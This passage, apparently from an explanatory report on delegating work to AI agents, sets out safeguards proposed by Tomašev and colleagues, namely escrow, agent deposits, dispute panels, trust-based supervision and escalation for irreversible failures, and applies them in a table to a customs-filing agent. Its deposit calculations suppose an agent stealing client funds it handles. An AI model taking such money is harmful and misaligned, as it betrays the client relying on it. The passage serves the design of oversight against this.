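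Escrow protects the fee while the agent is still unproven. In the arrangement Tomašev and colleagues propose, the agent also puts up a deposit before it starts. The client can challenge the work within a fixed period but must put up a matching deposit to do so, which discourages false complaints. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides who is right. A mistake discovered after the period ends still counts against the agent's reputation, but the client can no longer recover any money.

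A separate deposit can cover money that the agent handles for the client. If a newcomer could steal $100 and start again under another name for free, its deposit should be at least $100. An established agent that would lose $38 in future earnings by stealing the same amount needs a deposit of only $62, so the requirement can fall as the agent's expected future earnings grow. The agent must not be able to withdraw the deposit until the client has checked its work.

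Tomašev and colleagues suggest combining these steps. An agent that had earned little trust would have a cap on transaction value and mandatory supervision, and both would ease as its record grew. A sudden drop in its reputation would cancel its permissions at once, whereas the passport's tiers are permanent.

### Matching the safeguards to the job

The importer must also consider whether it can undo a failure. If the broker can correct a wrong file before anyone uses it, the importer loses little more than time and the cost of the correction. Once the goods have shipped or the money has left the account, it may lose the full amount. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but would have it stop the work or call in a person if the failure is serious and irreversible.

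The table applies this to the candidate with 119 successes in 127 sessions. The value at risk is the larger of two amounts, the cost of a wrong file and what the agent could steal. The dividing lines come from the $38 limit on theft, the $230 limit on mistakes, and the $3,000 loss at which the importer would need a 99% success rate. A newcomer should get the safeguards from the next row down until it has completed about 30 checked jobs.

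| Value at risk | The importer can undo a failure | The importer can't undo a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $40 | Hire the agent and hold its fee in escrow | Do the same, and have the broker look at a few codes before filing |
| $40 to $230 | Hire the agent with escrow, and have the broker check a random sample after delivery | Have the broker check the doubtful products before filing, and require a deposit for any money above $38 that the agent handles |
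| $230 to $3,000 | Use the agent's file as a draft, if the broker can review all of it for less than the $30 saved | Have the broker approve every code before filing, and keep the duty payments out of the agent's hands |
| Over $3,000 | Have the broker do the job, with the agent's file as a second opinion | Have the broker do the job, and give the agent no access to money or filing systems |
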